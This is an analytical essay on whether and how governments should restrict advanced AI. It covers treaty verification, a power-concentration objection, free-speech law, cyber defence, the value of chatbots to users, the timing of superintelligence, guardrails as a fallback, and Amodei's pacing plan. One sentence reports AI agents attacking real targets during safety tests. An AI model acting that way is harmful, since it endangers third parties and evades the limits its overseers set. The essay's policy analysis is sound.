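Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before they signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. India and Pakistan, which had not signed, tested in 1998. In the quarter-century after that, only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion, even though the treaty has never legally come into force. Nuclear explosions shake the ground, and a network of more than 300 monitoring stations can detect even small ones. The US has accused Russia of tests too small for the network to identify, so the ban may not have held completely.

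Obeying the ban also required little sacrifice from the established nuclear powers, which already had data from hundreds of tests and could maintain their weapons with computer simulations. North Korea had no such data and went ahead with testing.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the truth only in 1992. Outsiders struggled to prove the violation because a vaccine laboratory needs much of the same equipment as a weapons laboratory.

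Outsiders can see today's largest training runs, as they can nuclear tests. Work on algorithms is harder to see, like biological research, and small training runs fall somewhere in between. A high cap on compute is therefore easier to verify than a low one, and a ban on dangerous research is harder to verify than either. Countries would also give up far more by complying than they did under the test ban if advanced AI turned out to be as valuable as the companies hope, and nobody has a substitute to offer them like the simulations that replaced nuclear tests.

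### Howard's argument about power

Howard also argues that rules meant to make AI safe can concentrate power dangerously. His target was *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for advanced models, and many of whose authors had links to OpenAI or Google. The argument goes like this:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that people won't use it to do harm.
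2. To meet a safety standard, a company must therefore keep the model to itself and offer the public only a restricted service.
3. People inside the company can still use the full model, which is far more powerful than the service.
4. They can also use it to build better models, so their lead grows.
5. Everyone who wants power then tries to steal the model, train another one or take control of the company or its regulator.

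If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, Howard thinks the rules could lead to something worse than the danger they were meant to prevent. He would regulate how people use AI, require companies to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and publish the models so that everyone can help defend against misuse.

The second step is probably too strong, because regulators can accept a low risk instead of demanding a guarantee. Otherwise the argument is a serious objection to licences, on top of the compliance costs that already favour large companies. It is weaker against a ban that binds everyone, because nobody would then have the advantage that a licence gives to those allowed the full model.

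A ban would leave some advantages in place. MIRI's draft would preserve access to current AI, so the companies that own today's strongest closed models would keep their lead for as long as the ban lasted. The treaty body could also test new models in secret to update its limits. Other countries would join a system in which the US and China each had a veto. Armies might demand exemptions, and the November agreement between Trump and Xi assumes that they will use AI. A ban avoids Howard's objection only if it binds governments as well as companies, and even then it protects the current leaders from new competitors.

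Howard also wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because models do nothing until somebody uses them. That has become harder to believe since 2023, because agents have attacked real targets during safety tests, before any customer had used them. The objections to scraping and electricity use also concern training itself.

### Free speech

In the US, a restriction would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In the 1990s the government classed encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to publish it online, where foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written an encryption program, sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the program's source code was speech and that the licence rule was unconstitutional. The court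 later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

A model's parameters are less like speech, since nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers to learn the author's ideas. Courts also allow laws that regulate what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), appeals judges accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it.

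A compute cap would probably be the easiest restriction to defend in court, because it limits computation regardless of what the model outputs. If a court thought the cap affected speech, it would most likely ask whether the cap served an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied this kind of test in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law that could shut down an app with 170 million American users.

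A rule against publishing parameters would be riskier because it would resemble the licence that Bernstein challenged. A ban on chatbots would also raise the question of whether their answers are speech that users have a right to receive. In 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, Judge Anne Conway declined to treat a companion chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. The Sanders and Casar bill's provision on systems that can deceive humans might be especially open to challenge, because a court could see it as a rule about what a system says.

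### Security flaws and the loss of defensive tools

People who obey a ban may lose the best tools for protecting themselves from those who don't. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used on an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Without those models, the flaws might have gone unnoticed until an attacker found them.

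The same event also shows why people want to restrict the models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass attacks, so in this case the defenders seem to have been fast enough.

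Defenders currently have a head start. If the best open-weight model is six or seven months behind at hacking, people with access to the leading closed models have about that long to find and fix a flaw before anyone can download a model that would find it. If American companies stopped and foreign developers of open-weight models kept their current pace, that head start would be gone by the following summer. Bessent's argument for keeping the American lead is therefore strong against a ban that stops only American companies.

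This argument is much weaker against a ban that everyone obeys. Suppose existing models can find 1,000 flaws in a widely used program, and its developers fix a fifth of the remaining ones each month. After a year, about 69 are left (1,000 × 0.8¹²). Attackers still have the same models, but fewer flaws to exploit. If the models kept improving, each new generation would expose more. New code would add flaws, and many old devices never receive fixes, but over time a worldwide freeze could favour defenders.

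Governments could also exempt security teams from a ban, much as Anthropic limited access to Mythos. This would preserve the head start, but it would give a small group the full power of models that the public couldn't use, which is what Howard fears. A specialised tool that only searched code for flaws would pose fewer other dangers, and a rule against only general-purpose models would allow it. The Sanders and Casar bill might not, because its list of forbidden traits includes the ability to hack into computers.

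## Weighing the benefits given up against the harms avoided

Premise 5 is that the harms restriction prevents outweigh its drawbacks. Besides the burden of enforcement, restriction has three kinds of drawback. People may lose uses they already have, such as a chatbot that helps a student with homework. Discoveries may come later, so that a drug that AI could have found in 2030 might not reach patients until 2040. If governments never lift the ban, some discoveries may never be made.

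Whether the benefits given up are current or future depends on what governments restrict. Miotti's ban on superintelligence would still allow today's chatbots, so nearly all the benefits lost would be future ones. Amnesty and Gebru object to products that people use now, and removing those would take away benefits immediately.

### How many people use the models

The Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 18.8 per cent of working-age people worldwide, or about a billion, used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8 per cent in the Global North and 16.2 per cent in the Global South. Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised activity on its own platforms, scaled up to each country's working-age population. Because the South has so many more people, these rates imply that about two-thirds of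 users live there. A worldwide ban on generative AI would therefore take it from more people in poorer countries than in rich ones.

The estimates are rough. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that some countries are assigned a regional average and that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 Americans in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that person's occupation, then asked which the worker did and which involved generative AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers used it. The share was above 70 per cent in only one occupation in six, and no single task had a usage rate that high. Use was highest in management, finance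 and computing, and lowest in personal services and manual work.

Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". For every task in the survey, at least three in ten workers still manage without generative AI, so withdrawing it now would slow many people down but probably stop few jobs from getting done. But experienced users apply the tools to more tasks, which suggests that people will come to depend on them more. If so, a ban would disrupt more work each year it is delayed, which gives its supporters a reason to act early.

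### What the models are worth to their users

Most users pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales understate their value. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, instead asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted at each price, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. The total for the country is then

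$124.50 × 115 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

Economists call this consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raises the total to $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while the average valuation had fallen slightly.

Half of users would accept $11.40 or less, so the average of $124.50 is a misleading guide to the typical user. The 12 per cent who refused even $500 contribute about $60 of that average when each is counted at $500.

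The offers were hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they would in a survey. The number of users is also uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume, based on another survey, that 56 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 use generative AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share of working-age Americans at 31.3 per cent, which would cut the March total to about $96 billion. The true difference is probably smaller, since the people Microsoft misses are likely to be light users who value the tools less. The total could also be too low, because the heaviest users might want far more than $500, and giving up chatbots for a year may be more than twelve times as bad as giving them up for a month.

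Legislators who use the figure to judge a ban face two further problems. First, survey respondents imagined losing their own chatbots while everyone else kept theirs. A student might want $100 to give up a chatbot alone, for fear of falling behind, but willingly give it up if the whole class had to do the same. Second, the question covered chatbots of every size. If small models preserved four-fifths of the value, restricting large ones would cost American users about $37 billion a year instead of $183 billion.

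Consumer surplus leaves out AI's effect on the wider economy, and economists disagree about how large that effect will be. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2024 that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, worth roughly $200 billion a year at the economy's present size. Erik Brynjolfsson sees the potential for "massive productivity gains". Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low because he made it before AI agents could do long jobs with little help, but nobody has a reliable newer estimate.

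### Who gains and who is harmed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that frequent users valued chatbots most, and that income made little difference. But many of the people harmed are not users. Amnesty International argues that the environmental burden of data centres falls disproportionately on "Global Majority" countries, broadly those outside the West. It also reports that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse overwhelmingly portray girls, who gain nothing from the image generators. The total benefit can exceed the total harm even if these people only lose. In principle, those who benefit could compensate those who are harmed, but this helps only if someone enforces the payment.

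Poorer countries might lose less from a restriction than one would expect from their number of users. According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, developing countries would benefit more from cheap "small AI", built for particular tasks and adapted to local languages, than from building the most advanced models themselves. A restriction on large models would preserve most of that benefit, unless the small models depend on large ones for training.

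### Aguirre's argument for waiting

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre admits that slower progress against disease is "a real cost". He nevertheless sees an "enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting versus rushing", because almost everyone would still get the benefits if people waited until they could build advanced AI safely, whereas a disaster could be permanent.

The argument can be put as a rule. Let ΔP be the amount by which waiting reduces the probability of disaster, L the loss if disaster happens, b the yearly benefit of having the technology, and T the years of delay. Waiting is better when

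ΔP × L > b × T

Suppose advanced AI would add $5 trillion a year to the world economy and a ban delays it by ten years. A disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive. Valuing each life at $1 million, which is low (American regulators use more than $10 million), makes L $8,000 trillion. If ten years of safety research cut the probability of disaster from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, then

0.01 × $8,000 trillion = $80 trillion

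$5 trillion × 10 = $50 trillion

and waiting is better. If the research cuts the probability only to 9.5 per cent, waiting prevents $40 trillion of expected loss, and it is no longer worth the delay.

All of these numbers are guesses, and a small change in one of them reversed the answer. A more modest way to use the rule is to calculate the break-even reduction in risk, here b × T ÷ L or about 0.6 percentage points, and ask whether it is plausible. A reduction of that size will be easy to believe for someone who agrees with Paul Christiano that the risk of a takeover is high. But someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1 per cent should reject the ban however good the research is, because waiting can reduce the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points.

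### People who die during the delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make loss of control a serious subject with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and has since made the best-known case against a long wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence would have saved them, those who die before it is built lose its benefits for good. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

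Suppose the worked example includes these deaths and superintelligence would prevent half of them. At $1 million each, the 31 million lives saved a year add $31 trillion to b, raising it from $5 trillion to $36 trillion. A ten-year delay then costs $360 trillion and is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of disaster by at least 4.5 percentage points.

Bostrom counts years of life instead of dollars. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence now, with a probability x of killing everyone, gives people more expected years than never launching it if

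(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

This startling figure compares launching now with never launching, and few supporters of a ban want to wait for ever. Bostrom therefore also considers a delay during which research makes the technology safer. In the simplest version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5 per cent), m₁ the rate afterwards (0.07 per cent), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, p is about 19 per cent. The formula gives these delays:

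| Risk if launched today | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years |
| 50% | 1% | None |

The last row looks odd, but when research achieves almost nothing, people who wait mostly just die waiting.

These delays are probably too short, because they are based on a death rate that is too high for the near future. Bostrom chose 2.5 per cent so that the average person would have 40 years left, but that rate implies more than 200 million deaths next year, over three times the number he cites. At the actual rate of about 0.75 per cent, the threshold falls from 19 per cent to 6 per cent, and the 8-month delay becomes about 11 years. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best delay would be somewhat shorter, but still years long. Bostrom's more elaborate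 versions, in which the best pause is mostly months or a few years, start from the same 2.5 per cent. In a note on the forum LessWrong, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

The choice of whose lives to count matters even more. Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, and one critic on the forum complained that Bostrom should have made clearer how much the conclusion depends on such assumptions. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) looked at the choice for humanity as a whole and was surprised that accepting a risk of even a few per cent, far below the 97 per cent, could be rational. Binder also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing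 to take bigger risks.

Interests differ even among people alive now. Bostrom reasons that people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Not all older people agree. Haggstrom, writing at 58 in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom accepts that older people may prefer a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but adds that the young also have parents they want to save.

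Aguirre's best reply is that Tool AI might prevent many of these deaths without superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that an effective treatment for ageing, perhaps found with specialised AI, could justify a much longer delay. He doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, although the estimate could change his conclusion.

### Whether a pause would reduce the risk

The argument for waiting also assumes that people use the time well. Bostrom lists ways in which a pause could backfire:

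- Development moves to military programmes or less cooperative countries.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances dangerously fast once the pause ends.
- People see an early pause as pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.
- The world stays exposed to other dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent.

If a pause leaves the probability of disaster unchanged, the severity of the disaster can't justify the delay. If a pause raises that probability, a more severe disaster is a stronger reason against it. Supporters therefore need evidence that safety research would advance faster than the dangers during the delay.

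Bostrom would rather pause late. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so a pause of a few months then might achieve more than years of waiting now. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan's weakness is that companies would have to stop just when the reward was closest and their rivals were only months behind. It also assumes that the finished system would stay under control while people studied it. Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy.

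### The precautionary principle

Supporters of restriction can also appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. The version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992 lets them act against serious or irreversible damage before they have full scientific certainty, provided the measures are cost-effective. A stronger version, in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. Aguirre's demand that developers guarantee control before they build the most capable systems is an example of the stronger version.

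The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator may expose patients to side effects by approving a new medicine, or let them die of the disease by withholding it. Similarly, a government risks losing control of a powerful AI model by allowing it, or missing a vaccine the model might have helped develop by banning it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

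One answer is to apply the principle only to catastrophes, and Sunstein accepts a version limited to the worst of them. That helps Aguirre and Miotti's case, since human extinction is worse than a delayed vaccine. But extinction and the death of a patient who needed the vaccine are both irreversible, so Aguirre and Miotti still have to compare the sizes and probabilities of the two losses, as the rule for waiting requires.

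The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. If it falls on the developer, as under a licensing law, the break-even point is a guide to how much proof to ask for. In the first worked example, a developer could defeat the case for waiting by showing that the total risk was below 0.6 per cent. This standard is far less than a guarantee, but experts disagree as widely as Christiano and his critics, so they would probably not accept that any developer had met it for superintelligence. Companies should have to support their promises too. A company that opposes a ban because of future cures ought to give some reason to think that smaller or specialised models wouldn't lead to them.

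### Rights and proportionality

The rule for waiting suits the argument from loss of control, which concerns an uncertain future event that people might make less likely. It doesn't suit Amnesty's argument about privacy, because companies have already collected the data and waiting ten years would not mean anyone had consented.

Amnesty also objects to weighing the benefits against the harms at all. A right is supposed to protect a person even when many others would each gain a little from violating it. A cost-benefit analyst might divide $183 billion among about 340 million Americans, which is roughly $540 each, and ask whether the average person's loss of privacy is worth more than that. But most people wouldn't let the police read everyone's letters just because the fall in burglary was worth more, in dollars, than the lost privacy. If scraping violates the right to privacy, then on this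 view the popularity of chatbots doesn't justify it.

Defenders of the models can reply that human rights law weighs benefits too. Privacy is not an absolute right, and Amnesty International's own summary of the legal test includes "ensuring that the benefits outweigh any potential harm". Amnesty holds that indiscriminate mass surveillance is never proportionate, so it does not weigh the benefits and harms case by case. The European Court of Human Rights was less strict in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021). It accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk with strong safeguards, although it found Britain's inadequate. If scraping is comparable to bulk interception, that ruling supports strict conditions more than a ban.

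Proportionality still differs from cost-benefit analysis, because judges count only benefits that serve a legitimate aim, ask whether a less intrusive method would achieve it, and don't put a price on privacy. The $124.50 a month that users would demand for giving up their chatbots would therefore carry little weight, and much less than a model's value in diagnosing disease. These benefits are hard to separate in a general-purpose model, because the same training data helps it diagnose disease and write advertisements. A court could ask whether a model trained on less personal data would diagnose equally well. If it would, the developer could not use the medical benefit to justify the extra scraping.

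## Supporting guardrails as a fallback

Someone who accepts all five premises may still live in a country that won't adopt a ban any time soon. In the US, the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects for AI legislation. But Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A supporter of restriction has to decide whether to back guardrails in the meantime.

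A person can oppose a practice and still want rules for it without contradiction. Amnesty opposes the death penalty in every case, but it also presses countries that keep the penalty to guarantee fair trials and to spare people who were children at the time of the crime. It is harder to say whether winning such rules makes a ban less likely.

### Four half measures

Hartzog and colleagues argue against settling for guardrails. They define a half measure as a policy too weak for the risks it addresses, usually because it is procedural, narrow or hard to enforce, and they criticise four kinds.

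| Half measure | Example | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A company publishes a list of its data sources | People can see a problem and still have no power to fix it |
| Technical improvement | A developer makes facial recognition equally accurate for all races | A more accurate system is also a better tool for surveillance |
| Self-imposed standards | A company adopts an ethics code | Nobody can enforce it, and companies tend to renounce only what they don't profit from |
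| Individual control | Users must consent to the use of their data | The company designs the choices, and private choices don't solve collective problems |

Several American laws show the weakness. In 2023 California required an inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use, including a description of any measures against bias. An agency with no such measures can leave the description blank. New York City set up a task force on automated decisions in 2017 but gave it no real power to make agencies disclose which systems they were using.

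Hartzog and colleagues say that all four kinds of measures are worth pursuing. They treat transparency and technical improvement as foundations for stronger rules, but call ethics codes ineffective. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*), Hartzog (2023) called half measures "necessary but insufficient" and warned that, on their own, they may give lawmakers a false sense of security.

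Hartzog and colleagues also argue that legislators who go straight to guardrails skip the question of whether a system should exist. They say a Maryland law on police use of facial recognition, for example, may contain useful limits but also makes the practice look legitimate. They reject the common view that technology is neutral and that the law should regulate only its uses, because a design makes some things easier whoever uses it. Facial recognition, for instance, makes people easier to watch. This argument directly challenges the approach that Wang and colleagues favour.

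They propose these stronger rules, among others:

- a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies to use people's data or design products against those people's interests
- duties to take care and keep information confidential
- bans on practices such as emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and fully automated hiring and firing
- limits on collecting and sharing data, including protection against scraping
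- liability for companies that supply the means of doing harm, and personal consequences for executives
- licences, protection for whistleblowers and a right for individuals to sue

None of these would ban large general-purpose models, though strict protection against scraping might make them much harder to train. Hartzog and colleagues also dismiss the debate about extinction as a red herring. Their essay is therefore a strong argument for binding rules but gives little support to Aguirre's cap or Miotti's ban.

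### Do partial rules lead to bans?

Supporters of guardrails as a fallback point out that they reduce some harm now. A filter that stops most scam messages helps people this year, whether or not a ban passes. Guardrails can also create the institutions that a ban would need. To enforce a compute cap, a government must know who owns the chips, employ people who can test models, and protect employees who report violations. Even a law that only requires developers to register and report large training runs would provide much of this.

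Opponents fear that guardrails make a ban harder to win. Official approval reassures the public, while people and businesses come to rely on the product, as Bick and colleagues' survey suggests is already happening with generative AI. Legislators who have just passed a large AI law may also feel that they have dealt with the subject.

Tobacco regulation gives both sides some evidence. In 1964 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. The next year, Congress replaced this order with a milder law that required a warning only on packs and barred states from requiring anything stronger on them. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a later version of the law blocked some claims by smokers that companies had failed to warn them, so a transparency rule ended up protecting the industry from some liability.

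Congress went further in 2009, when it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wide powers over tobacco but expressly forbade it to ban all cigarettes or to cut their nicotine to zero. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the law, and competitors complained that it would protect Philip Morris's lead.

Other partial rules did lead to stricter ones. Spain banned smoking in most workplaces in 2006 but let small bars decide whether to allow it, and most did. The exemption visibly failed, and in 2011 Spain banned smoking in all bars and restaurants. Partial rules can also achieve a lot without a ban. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 11 per cent in 2023, after decades of warnings, taxes, advertising limits and smoke-free laws.

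The record on facial recognition is also mixed. San Francisco banned its use by city departments in 2019, when there were few other rules on it. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's permission, but a year later it allowed them to use it subject to accuracy standards and other conditions. New Orleans retreated from its ban in a similar way. In both places, guardrails replaced a ban because they gave legislators a respectable way to let the police use the technology again. But King County, Washington, passed its own ban in 2021 even though a 2020 state law had set conditions for government use.

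An Illinois law from 2008 complicates the essay's criticism of individual control. It requires companies to get consent before they collect face scans, and it lets people sue those that don't. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case and shut down its facial recognition system in 2021. In 2022 Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of photographs, agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies. Facebook attributed its shutdown to broader public concern, so the law may not have been decisive. Still, a consent rule with a large penalty seems to have achieved more than many outright bans on police use of facial recognition.

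These cases are too few to support a general claim that guardrails lead to bans or prevent them, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the partial rules. The wording of each law seems to have mattered more. The American tobacco laws restricted what states or regulators could do later, while the laws in Spain and Washington State left room for stricter rules.

### When to ask for both

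A campaign can ask for a ban alone, or for a ban with guardrails as a fallback. Asking for both may lower the chance of a ban, because legislators would learn that the campaign will settle for less. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a ban is worth 100 to the campaign and guardrails are worth 30.

| | Ban alone | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a ban | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of guardrails if the ban fails | 20% | 50% |
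| Expected value | 15.4 | 20.1 |

The expected values come from adding the two ways of winning something:

Ban alone: 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 0.20 × 30 = 15.4

Both: 0.06 × 100 + 0.94 × 0.50 × 30 = 20.1

Asking for both is better here, even though it cuts the campaign's chance of a ban by two-fifths. Asking for the ban alone becomes better when guardrails are worth less than about 14, or a seventh as much as a ban. A campaigner who thinks guardrails do almost nothing against loss of control, and values them at 5, would do better to ask for the ban alone (10.9 against 8.4). Someone mainly worried about privacy could reasonably value strict filtering and an enforceable right to object at well over 14.

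The campaign's initial chance of winning a ban also matters. If guardrails are worth 30 and the ban has a 10 per cent chance, asking for both is better unless it cuts that chance below about 0.5 per cent. If the ban has a 50 per cent chance, asking for both is better only if that chance stays above about 45 per cent. A fallback is therefore most useful to a campaign that is unlikely to win, and a campaign should be more reluctant to offer one as its support grows.

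The table leaves out later attempts to pass a ban. Suppose that if no law passes now, a ban has a 20 per cent chance in a few years. The campaigner who values guardrails at 30 should accept them even if they end all hope of a ban, because 30 is more than 20 per cent of the 100 assigned to a ban. The campaigner who values them at 5 should accept them only if the chance of a later ban stays above about 16 per cent. Whether partial rules lead to bans therefore matters much more to the second campaigner's decision than to the first's.

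### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei first called for slower AI development in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements, which Stanton describes:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk was unacceptable.
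3. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
4. A waiting period would delay the use of a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose each new model halves the time needed to build the next, from 180 days to 90, then 45 and so on. These times never add up to more than 360 days, so progress would run out of control within a year. A 60-day wait prevents this, because no model can speed up the work until 60 days after it is finished. Developers could still use their older models in the meantime, so the rule would slow research without stopping it. It would have little effect while new models took many months to build, but much more if that time shrank to weeks. A company might avoid the rule by building a series of slightly better models,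 none of which counted as "significantly" more capable than the last.

This is much stronger than the half measures in Hartzog and colleagues' essay, because an outsider could stop a model. But Amodei does not offer it as a step towards a ban. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

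VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customise. His point about fixed costs is fair, although the largest companies would also face the waiting period and could have their models blocked. His point about small models is weaker because the plan is for frontier models, and legislators could make that limit explicit.

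Other critics think the companies have too much influence over the plan. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation in September but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's comparison of voluntary monitoring of Anthropic with banking supervision, which works only because governments can punish banks. Karpf also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

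The November plan addresses part of this criticism. Amodei now writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and he wants the duties written into law. But Anthropic's conduct partly supports the critics. It has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, however, and Amodei says the delay helped it fix more than 18,000 security problems. This is modest evidence that extra time can produce useful safety work, at least on security.

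For someone who shares Miotti's fears, the main weakness of Amodei's plan is that it puts the burden of proof on the government. The government would have to find an unacceptable risk before it blocked a model, and tests may miss what a model can do. Aguirre would instead make the developer prove first that it can control the model. VandeHei and Allen report that even some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. A supporter of a ban could back Amodei's plan but try to amend it so that a model stays blocked until the evaluators approve it.

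### The employees' letter and Amnesty's combination

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks for less than Amodei does. It warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It therefore asks the US government to back work with other countries on technical and legal tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, whose perplexity measure OpenAI has since proposed for setting limits, and Jared Kaplan, who criticised that measure.

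The letter asks only for the ability to slow down. A supporter of a ban could object that it commits nobody to anything and that the signatories can keep building the models in the meantime. An opponent like Howard could object that tools for controlling everyone's computing would be dangerous in a government's hands, even if it promised to use them only in an emergency. Both objections have some force, but the tools would be useful for enforcing a ban or a treaty, and developing them doesn't require anyone to declare an existing model safe. This may be the easiest compromise to support for a campaign that fears making the models look legitimate.

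John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a comment on the letter that he would also like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government. By Hartzog and colleagues' standard, these mechanisms would be self-imposed until a law required them.

Amnesty asks for guardrails as well as a ban on standalone products. It would require impact assessments for whatever remained legal, including data centres. The assessments are not a substitute for the ban, because the two mostly apply to different things. But if legislators adopted only the assessments, those assessments would apply to the products that Amnesty considers unlawful. Hartzog and colleagues list assessments among the procedures that companies turn into box-ticking.

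A developer could argue that the ban is unnecessary if assessments and data protection work well enough. Amnesty's least-restrictive-measure test lends some support to this objection. Amnesty could answer that identifying a violation in an assessment does not end it. Amnesty would then need to say what happens when a company fails an assessment, for example that the company must withdraw the product until it has removed the personal data.

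### Terms for accepting guardrails

The tobacco laws suggest that the most damaging terms a campaign could accept in a guardrails law are those that forbid a regulator to ban the product, or that stop states and cities from passing stricter laws. A campaign might reasonably oppose an otherwise useful law that contained either. Protecting companies that comply from lawsuits would also do harm, because it would remove a reason to avoid building dangerous models.

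Other terms could keep a later ban possible. If a law expired after three years, legislators would have to reconsider whether the models should exist, and they would have test results and incident reports that they don't have today. If the law required developers to withdraw any model that failed a test, each failure would show the public what a ban might prevent. But an expiry date is also risky, because the guardrails could lapse without a replacement, for example under a government hostile to regulation. It would be safer to keep the guardrails in force and let only the permission to train larger models expire.
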